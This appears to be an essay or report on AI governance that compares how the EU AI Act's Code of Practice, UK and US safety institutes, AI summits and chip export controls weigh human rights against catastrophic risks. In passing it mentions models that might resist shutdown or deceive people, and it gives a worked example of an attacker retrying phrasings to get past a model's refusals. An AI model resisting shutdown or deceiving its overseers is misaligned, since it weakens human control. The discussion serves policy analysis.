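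The final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, restores part of what the third draft removed. It names five types of risk, one for each kind of harm listed in Article 3(65), including harm to fundamental rights. Signatories must list possible systemic risks of all five types, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. Separately, they must always assess the four specified risks.

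A rights risk that gets through this process receives much the same treatment as a biological risk. The company must gather evidence, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It has slightly more freedom in judging a rights risk, because it can use criteria other than risk tiers if tiers would not suit that risk. After the third draft, the drafters also added capabilities that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of dangerous capabilities.

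### The objections to the third draft

CDT makes the fullest legal case against the change. It argues that the drafters added a second condition. A model must first be advanced enough for the heavier duties to apply, and then each risk must come from the capabilities that make it advanced. An ordinary fault in a model that millions of people use could therefore escape assessment. CDT points to Recital 110, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy when it describes systemic risks. It also notes that the "serious incidents" developers must report include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd for legislators to require developers to report such breaches but not to look for the risk of them.

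*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter of March 2025 from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other organisations and individuals, adds the practical objection that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had selected, so an omission at the start would weaken every later check. The letter also reports an argument that the shorter list would make compliance easier because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. Its signatories reply that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

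The consumer organisation BEUC was milder in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted that the Act limited what the drafters could do, but said the law left ample room for better consumer protection. The list of systemic risks was one of its two main concerns.

Negotiators of the Act from the European Parliament and from Spain, which had chaired the governments' side of the talks, wrote to the responsible commissioner that a risk could be systemic because of a model's reach. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) makes the same argument. Caroli, who helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, reveals that its drafters took Recital 110 almost entirely from the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI, which covers bias and privacy as well as weapons. The negotiators' accounts are good evidence of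 what they intended, but a recital or a later letter cannot remove a condition that they left in the definition itself.

The chairs maintained their position on the principle in a statement published with the final text. They wrote that, at its core, the legal definition requires a risk to be specific to frontier capabilities. They asked the Commission to say in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks.

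### Does large-scale discrimination qualify?

The drafters are right that "specific" is a condition that a model's wide reach does not satisfy. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings of the word.

The first reading requires a category of harm to be found only in the most advanced models. That excludes discrimination, because older models discriminate too. But older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, and they pose some biological risk, so this reading would remove much of the compulsory list as well.

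Under the second reading, a risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Biological weapons qualify if a new model gives an attacker much more help than an old one. The third and broadest reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them, as with writing text. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred something this broad, but they conclude that the second reading fits the law best, partly because the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

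Under the second reading, the answer for discrimination depends on what one holds constant. Suppose employers use recruitment software built on an older model to screen 100,000 applications a year from members of a minority, and it unfairly rejects 2 per cent of them. A newer model makes this mistake half as often. It is also so much more useful that employers apply it to 10 million applications:

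older model: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 unfair rejections

newer model: 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 unfair rejections

The harm is fifty times greater, but if employers had used the older model just as widely, it would have unfairly rejected 200,000 applications. The new model therefore raised the risk if wider use counts as a consequence of better capabilities, but halved it if the two models are compared at the same level of use. The comparison is simpler for biological weapons, because a model that can explain a step that earlier models could not increases the danger even if the number of users stays the same.

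Evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which training with human or AI feedback reduced some explicit bias in larger models, and other research in which implicit bias grew with size in the Llama and GPT families. CDT cites a study in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the strongest kind of evidence for the critics, because the bias gets worse as the model improves, even at the same level of use.

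The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Biased hiring keeps suitable people out of jobs, and biased credit scoring keeps them from borrowing, so both affect the market. A flaw in one model can also pass into every recruitment or lending product built on it. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, though they acknowledge that the link between bias and more advanced models is uncertain.

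The drafters therefore had good grounds for not presuming that discrimination is always systemic, but weaker grounds for treating it so differently from manipulation, since older models can also manipulate people and a wider audience also makes that harm worse. The final text is easier to defend than the third draft because it requires companies to look at the evidence on discrimination for each model. However, each company does this assessment itself, so a developer that runs few tests for bias will find little reason to add discrimination to the list.

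The drafters' other argument, that existing laws would deal with these harms better, works less well for the same recruitment software. If the Act classes the software as high-risk, its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its product's design or by providing technical information. The maker cannot retrain the underlying model. CDT adds that the third draft did not require the model's developer to tell the maker what it had done to detect bias in the training data. A private employer using the software would often not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

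Other digital laws leave similar gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not apply to a model that is only sold to recruiters. The Digital Markets Act does not require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR is more useful for privacy, although regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. If the AI Act does not class a product as high-risk, there may be no assessment of discrimination unless the model's developer carries one out.

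### What the rights side lost to

Drafts of the Code weakened the protection of rights, and the final text only partly restored it. This also matters beyond the Act, because the EU has declared that it will apply the Council of Europe's convention to private companies mainly through the Act.

It is less clear that work on catastrophic risk displaced it. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, and 16 of the third draft's 18 commitments concerned safety and security, so safety specialists had a large part in the process. But neither reason the drafters gave was that tests for discrimination would take effort away from tests on weapons or loss of control.

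Pressure from companies is another possible explanation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a March 2025 workshop spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. These views come from one side of the dispute and do not show what the chairs were thinking, but they fit the result, since the risks that remained compulsory were mostly ones leading developers had already begun to test for.

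If that explanation is correct, the safety side did not gain much at the expense of rights either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also signed the joint letter, said the Code's third draft relied largely on companies' existing practices. It saw value in a shared standard, but expected the Code to serve more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise safety standards. The safety side mainly gained legal backing for practices that some companies already followed voluntarily.

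The move from the Act to the Code also changed who made the decision. Elected legislators had written fundamental rights into the definition of systemic risk, and appointed experts then decided how much weight those words would have. This resembles regime shifting, but the legislators themselves had delegated the list of risks to the Code, and there is no sign that anyone planned this to weaken rights. Campaigners had to win the same argument twice, and the second time they had only a few weeks to comment on each draft.

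### Time, staff and overlapping duties

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final Code, but the Commission published it on 10 July. The dispute over rights may have contributed to the ten-week delay, as may disagreements about copyright and the burden on companies. The delay did little harm to safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the general-purpose rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were to start a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Because the Commission's powers are so new, the wording of the rules is still better evidence than their enforcement.

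Staff are the scarcer resource. In their statement, the chairs praised the AI Office's experts but said there were too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act. The statement is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that rights work caused it. The chairs blamed slow recruitment and competition for talent, and did not ask for anyone to be moved from the rights rules.

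Testers cannot easily switch between assessing discrimination and assessing catastrophic risks. The final Code requires each evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, shown, for example, by a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Someone who studies bias in hiring would not usually be qualified to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Requiring developers to assess discrimination would have taken money and computing time, but it would have drawn few biologists away from their work.

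The longer list might have had a larger cost in the AI Office, where the same officials read each company's report. Suppose a report on four risks takes an official 20 days to examine, and a fifth risk adds 5 days. With 15 providers, the upper end of the chairs' estimate of how many the rules would cover, the additional work would come to

15 × 5 = 75 working days

for one report from each, or about a third of one person's year. An office short of experts would notice the loss, but hiring one more person would more than make up for it.

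Legislators and drafters tried to avoid duplication. Signatories may refer to information they already gave the AI Office, and they need not repeat assessments that are still valid. Recital 118 covers models built into very large platforms or search engines. If the platform meets its duties under the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the earlier law does not cover.

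This is a rare case in which a law concerned largely with rights and online harms takes precedence over one with rules on frontier safety. An assessment under the Digital Services Act looks at illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security and the wellbeing of users. It is poorly suited to finding out whether a model would resist being shut down, so the exception in Recital 118 is essential for governing catastrophic risk. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2025 proposal to amend the Act, would reinforce this arrangement by leaving prior investigations of such combined services to the Commission team that handles the Digital Services Act. That would spare companies a second inquiry, but it would also leave questions about frontier models to officials whose main experience is with platforms, unless the AI Office lent them specialists.

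The Omnibus also matters to the argument over discrimination. The drafters relied on the rules for high-risk systems to cover what the Code left out, so any delay to those rules would leave people without that protection for longer, even if the general-purpose rules took effect on schedule.

A narrow definition of systemic risk can also weaken efforts to prevent catastrophes. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which older models may no longer count as advanced once new ones appear, even though they are still in use and just as dangerous. A dangerous capability could also stop counting as a systemic risk once it became common. If twenty models could give equally good instructions for making a nerve agent, the danger would be much greater than if only one could, but the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The four specified risks partly protect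 against this, since signatories must assess them in every model the rules cover, but models that have fallen outside the rules escape this requirement. Hacker and colleagues propose that the EU define systemic risk by the harm it could do, and decide separately which developers should have the heavier duties. Under that definition, both mass discrimination by an ordinary model and a weapons risk that had become common could count as systemic.

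The two sides did borrow some tools from each other. The third draft defined harmful manipulation partly by reference to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which belong to the rights rules, although the final text drops the reference. Rights campaigners borrowed more. They cited the International AI Safety Report, edited by Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, as proof that experts regard bias and privacy as risks of general-purpose AI. CDT praised the requirement to specify what level of each selected risk is unacceptable, and the third draft's stronger rules on independent assessment. It wanted developers to apply both to fundamental rights, and did not ask for any of the four safety risks to be removed from the list.

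## Safety institutes and AI summits

Under the EU's Code of Practice, AI companies assess most of their own risks. Several governments have set up safety institutes so that their own scientists can test advanced models too. A change at Britain's institute comes close to a natural experiment. In February 2025 ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If rights work had been taking up capacity, the institute should have been able to do noticeably more about catastrophic risk afterwards.

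### How an institute tests a model

A test begins when the developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, often before its public release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that they can measure everything it can do. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

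The testers then choose a danger and write tasks that would reveal it. For cyberattacks, they might ask the model to break into a simulated company network. For biology, they might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. They tell the developer what they find so it can fix weaknesses before release, and they publish some of the results. In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported that testing had found many vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

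The British institute can neither compel a company to take part in testing nor stop it from releasing a model. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. The next month, Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This was an appeal, because ministers had no legal power to order developers to withhold a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, as oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

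Rights advocates have their own reasons to want compulsory testing. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the Grok model from producing over three million sexualised images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Dodds then asked whether the voluntary approach needed review. Compulsory access would help only if testers checked for this problem, and a team searching for weapons risks might not.

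The American and European bodies differ from the British one mainly in their legal powers and their attitude to rights.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand it |
| Power over releases | None | None of its own | The Commission can order a recall |
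| Rights | No focus on bias or free speech | Not a stated priority | Part of the law it enforces |

The EU therefore has the strongest powers, but Britain has more experience using its testers. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The AI Office was still short of experts in July 2025, but it is the only one of the three bodies whose managers supervise both rights risks and frontier safety, so they could move staff between the two.

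### What Britain changed in February 2025

The UK's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with a broad remit. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", which includes knowledge of how technology and society affect each other. The planned tests covered biased outputs, discrimination and privacy, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The institute's first findings, in February 2024, included evidence of bias in AI models.

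On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office.

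Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit, although some journalists thought that ministers had abandoned safety as well. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

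The institute grew after the change. It reported just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and later, as the AI Security Institute, advertised more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its funding is harder to compare over time, because the government launched its predecessor, a task force, with £100 million that it did not assign to a single year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, or about 1.8 years of the earlier budget (120 ÷ 66).

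Its published work on catastrophic risk grew too:

- In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) put the fund at £15 million and listed Canada's safety institute among the partners.
- In December 2025 it summarised two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the subjects as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence.
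- In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

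Recruitment explains all this better than the idea that dropping rights topics freed capacity, though that idea also fits. If three of the original 30 researchers had worked on bias and all three had moved to catastrophic risk, recruitment would still have added about 70 people, more than twenty times as many. Models also became much more capable over the same period, which gave the institute more dangers to find and ministers more reason to fund it.

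Official statements also suggest that there was little capacity to free. Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both had an interest in making the change look smooth, so their statements are weaker evidence than a list of cancelled projects would be. But if they were right, bias work had never taken up much of the institute's time. Any capacity the change did free may have gone to the criminal misuse team, which deals with fraud and abuse images. These are serious harms, but not catastrophic ones in the sense used here.

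The British institute also kept more rights-related work than its new name suggests. Child sexual abuse material became a priority because ministers classed it as crime. The institute also studied how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. The Council of Europe's drafters had dropped a right to know this from their convention.

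The change weakened work on bias in practice as well as in name. Kyle assured the committee in his letter that the technology department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition had offered companies up to £400,000, about 0.6 per cent of the institute's annual budget, for ways to reduce discrimination in particular uses of AI. It did not give anyone access to unreleased frontier models, so the government gave up its best opportunity to find bias in those models before release.

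Some critics worried instead about the UK institute's military ties. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of frontier AI, which it considers risky in themselves. An institute that depends on defence colleagues could find it awkward to criticise their systems. The UK institute's later work on alignment and its letter to Burnham suggest that closer ties to security officials did not stop it from studying loss of control, but they do not show how freely it could report on a military system.

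### The American change

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in late 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*), and his administration's policy put American dominance in AI first. In March, *Wired* reported that the government had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside research partners. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

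Its new priorities included demonstrable risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, the study of foreign AI systems, and resistance to foreign rules that might burden American companies. Officials had therefore made both fairness and the language of safety unwelcome. The government's general dislike of regulation explains this better than competition between the two for the same resources, because fairness lost its place without safety gaining one.

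American interest in testing recovered when models became a visible threat to computer security. Stan reports that by October 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government review their models before release. There is no sign that work on fairness also recovered.

### Four summits

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the later summits, and each host had considerable freedom to choose the subject. France called its summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called its summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

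| Summit | Extreme risk | Human rights | Growth and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Listed with fairness, privacy and bias | Present, but secondary |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers discuss weapons, loss of oversight and risk thresholds | Listed among shared values | Innovation and inclusion placed beside safety |
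| Paris, February 2025 | No warning of catastrophe; a brief reference to earlier commitments | General references | Access, jobs, energy and competition |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes | Mostly through inclusion and access | Growth, skills, science and shared computing resources |

The AI summits made the most progress on extreme risk in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or deploy a model, and retreated the most in Paris nine months later.

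Rights are a poor explanation for that retreat. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophe and also listed rights concerns, so one text could cover both, and both had become weaker by Paris. Rights groups did not think they had won. The free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 complained in *AI Summit* (2025) that the Paris meeting paid "lip service to human rights" and hardly discussed potential risks. It found the Paris declaration's wording on rights weak and generic, and said the summit had favoured industry over civil society. However, ARTICLE 19 compared Paris with Bletchley as if Bletchley were the previous summit, which left out Seoul and made the change look more abrupt than it was.

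Development goals explain more of the summits' shift away from extreme risk. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley text, while about 60 countries signed the Paris one. Many of the new signatories had no frontier companies to regulate, and wider access to AI was more pressing for them than testing unreleased models. A summit lasts only a few days, so sessions on jobs, energy and access leave less time for extreme risk. This is the clearest case in the summit series of topics competing for limited time, though the competing topic was development rather than human rights. India's choice of themes a year later fits the same explanation.

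But development cannot explain how the richest countries behaved in Paris. ARTICLE 19 lists the investments that leaders were advertising around that time: $500 billion for the American Stargate project, €109 billion of private money in France and a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. British officials said that it lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal adequately with national security.

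Rivalry between countries had a more direct effect in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. One official said this was "because they're American companies", and the stated aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. In October Narayan announced that Britain would keep its early access, but declined to promise that this would last while the country relied on someone else's technology.

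For a few weeks, a safety institute lost access to one of the world's most important models for reasons unrelated to human rights. The dispute also shows that rivalry does not always reduce safety testing. The White House wanted the models tested, but by its own staff and to benefit American systems first.

Britain has meanwhile looked for other places to discuss extreme risk. Narayan said a 2026 summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together, and Burnham plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. This is a mild kind of forum shopping, since Britain is choosing new forums because the old one changed its subject. It did so to obtain more safety rules, not to escape rules on rights.

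### What the institutes share with one another

In November 2024, the AI safety institutes and equivalent offices of nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that they agreed to share research findings, domestic test results, ways to interpret tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to withhold.

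Thurnherr recommends sorting information by whether it might belong to a company and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model. If neither applies, as with testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and general testing software, Britain and the United States should share it by default. Detailed test methods and forecasts need case-by-case decisions, because the techniques that reveal a dangerous ability could also help a criminal use it. Pre-release test results and access to the model itself should normally not be shared with the network, since companies might stop cooperating if their secrets leaked.

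The events of 2026 support that caution about companies and governments, but they also show its drawback. Most members must rely on Britain and the United States to test a new model before release, and the White House's request briefly put Britain in the same position. Some countries now cooperate in pairs. The British institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

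Two institutes that test the same model for the same cyber skills may be duplicating work. Thurnherr thinks sharing tools and early results would prevent much of this, but also warns against a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same methods and misses the same faults. Some repetition is therefore useful while the science is new. Little of the duplication involves human rights, because the institutes rarely test for discrimination and human rights bodies rarely have access to unreleased models.

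The network's work includes some rights topics. In 2025 its members jointly tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, and privacy was one of the subjects. But none of the institutes' evaluations described here uses HUDERIA (the Council of Europe's impact assessment method) or any other formal human rights assessment. It would be easy to link safety evaluations with HUDERIA in Britain, which is home to both the safety institute and HUDERIA's co-developer, the Alan Turing Institute.

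### How broad should AI safety be?

British ministers excluded bias when they decided what counts as a serious AI risk. Some philosophers think this is a mistake about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. By that standard, work on bias, privacy and surveillance qualifies, as does work on terrorism and uncontrolled AI.

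They accept that many researchers would agree with this definition, but argue that these researchers often behave as if safety concerned only catastrophes caused by future systems. How safety is defined influences who receives funding, who works with whom and which experts politicians consult. A funder using a broad definition would compare projects by how much harm each could prevent, while one using a narrow definition might reject a good project on discrimination without making that comparison.

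A broad definition could also improve work on catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it is deceiving people, and that some kinds of discrimination also depend on how an algorithm reaches its decision. Researchers who study how models work internally could help with both. Studying persuasion requires psychologists as much as programmers, and the British institute's research director, Christopher Summerfield, is a neuroscientist.

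Supporters of specialised bodies can reply that a shared purpose does not require a shared team. The statistics of the tests differ, for one thing. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, and an attacker tries 20 different wordings, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

In the biological test, testers search for the worst answer the model will give, because one such answer may be enough for a disaster. Bias usually appears in averages, so testers can learn very little about it from one bad answer. If a recruitment model accepts 40 per cent of applicants from one group and 36 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another, testers would need about 2,300 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The biological test also requires security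 clearances and knowledge of pathogens, while the recruitment test requires knowledge of employment and equality law.

This is a good argument for separate teams, but a weaker one for giving only one of them early access to models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely and both to have a voice in politics, which separate teams could still do. An equality regulator could run its own tests without taking any biologists from the safety institute. Much of the software is already available, because the British institute has published its Inspect toolkit and began releasing more of its evaluation code in June 2026. But the regulator could test a model only once it was on sale, unless the developer agreed to give a second group of testers early access.

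## Export controls and computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and computing power needed to train and run it. Export controls on chips are one form of it. They don't require developers' agreement, because frontier models take enormous computing power to train and a few governments can cut off much of the chip supply. A safety institute in London, by contrast, can examine a new model only if the developer agrees. The United States began blocking sales to Chinese AI companies on human rights grounds in 2019, three years before it restricted advanced chips for China as a whole.

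### How a chip control works

An export rule names an item, sets a performance threshold, requires a licence to sell products above it, and limits who may use them. The rules for the H200, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, are an example.

American officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

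990 × 16 = 15,840.

Since late 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send China any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more. For years the Bureau reviewed chips like the H200 under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse a licence. In January, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is below a set limit.

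To qualify, the seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from the product as the United States has. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.

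Computing power suits this kind of control better than most parts of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites earlier research that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can withhold a chip, and officials can count both chips and operations. By contrast, nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

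These controls limit who can train a powerful model, but they do not require anyone to train it safely. An American developer may buy as many H200s as it can afford. The conditions about American customers protect a commercial and military lead and have nothing to do with catastrophe. Chip controls can serve safety, but governments also use them for other purposes.

### What a compute threshold measures

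Other rules set their threshold by the computing power that goes into a model. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and its training data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct itself. This gives a standard approximation:

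training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer would have to test the model and report serious incidents. Officials could calculate this before training began, without knowing what the model could do.

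The same simplicity causes mistakes. More computing power usually produces a more capable model, but this is only an observed pattern. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer when it answers a question, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether to count this computation. The threshold misses small specialised systems, such as the drug-discovery system that proposed chemical warfare agents in 2022, which needed far less computing power than any frontier model.

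Some proposals supplement compute thresholds with other criteria, such as the number of parameters, the quality of the data or the abilities developers expect the model to have. Each is harder to measure or enforce than a count of operations. Most researchers who support compute thresholds treat them as a first filter to pick out models for testing.

### Treaties based on a threshold

Several writers want to put such a threshold into an international agreement. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. Most would regulate much smaller models than those covered by existing or attempted laws such as President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

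| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | The 3.6 × 10^25 model as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 36,000 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 360 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 36 |
| PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3.6 |
| Biden's order; SB 1047 | 10^26 | 0.36 |

Some of the proposals have further tiers. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 operations, and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. The model in the example would break that ban. In 2024 Meta released a model of almost exactly the same size as the example for anyone to download, so such a treaty would prohibit training something that people around the world already have.

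The limits would also need frequent revision as methods improved. Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while another proposal would change the limits as often as every couple of months, which is faster than most treaty bodies work.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold and require audits above it. Two of them work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its management. A network of safety institutes could then halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. Britain's institute lacks this power even within Britain. The proposal would also depend heavily on the institutes' tests, and the British institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

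A compute treaty would do little for most human rights. Scholefield and colleagues count bias among the risks of malfunction, but leave out inequality and job losses because the proposals they reviewed do not apply to those harms. A biased hiring program can run on a model far below any of the proposed compute thresholds, so compute limits and human rights rules would seldom regulate the same conduct.

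### Human rights as grounds for controls

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. European Sanctions' *US export restrictions on 28 Chinese entities* (2019) lists a regional police bureau in Xinjiang, 19 subordinate bodies and eight AI companies. The official reason, quoted in WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019), was the organisations' part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

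The law firm Baker McKenzie described this as apparently the first time the Bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses. The restriction covered every product under American export rules, including ordinary goods that normally need no licence. The Bureau may list an organisation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation's activities threaten American national security or foreign policy interests. In this case, it treated abuses against people in another country as a foreign policy matter. In March 2023 it amended the rule to confirm that protecting human rights worldwide is a sufficient ground for listing.

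When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its chip rules in October 2022, it accused China of using advanced chips to commit human rights abuses, but it also cited weapons of mass destruction and faster military decisions. Its explanation for revising the rules a year later was narrower. It wrote that it was restricting China's ability to "modernize its military capabilities" in threatening ways (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

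Human rights were the only stated ground for the 2019 listings. In the 2022 rules, they were mostly an additional argument for a policy with military aims, and the rules could have covered the same chips and countries without them. The 2022 thresholds are also poorly suited to restricting surveillance. Software that recognises faces in camera footage can run on chips well below the limit, so a police force could go on buying what it needed while a laboratory training a frontier model could not.

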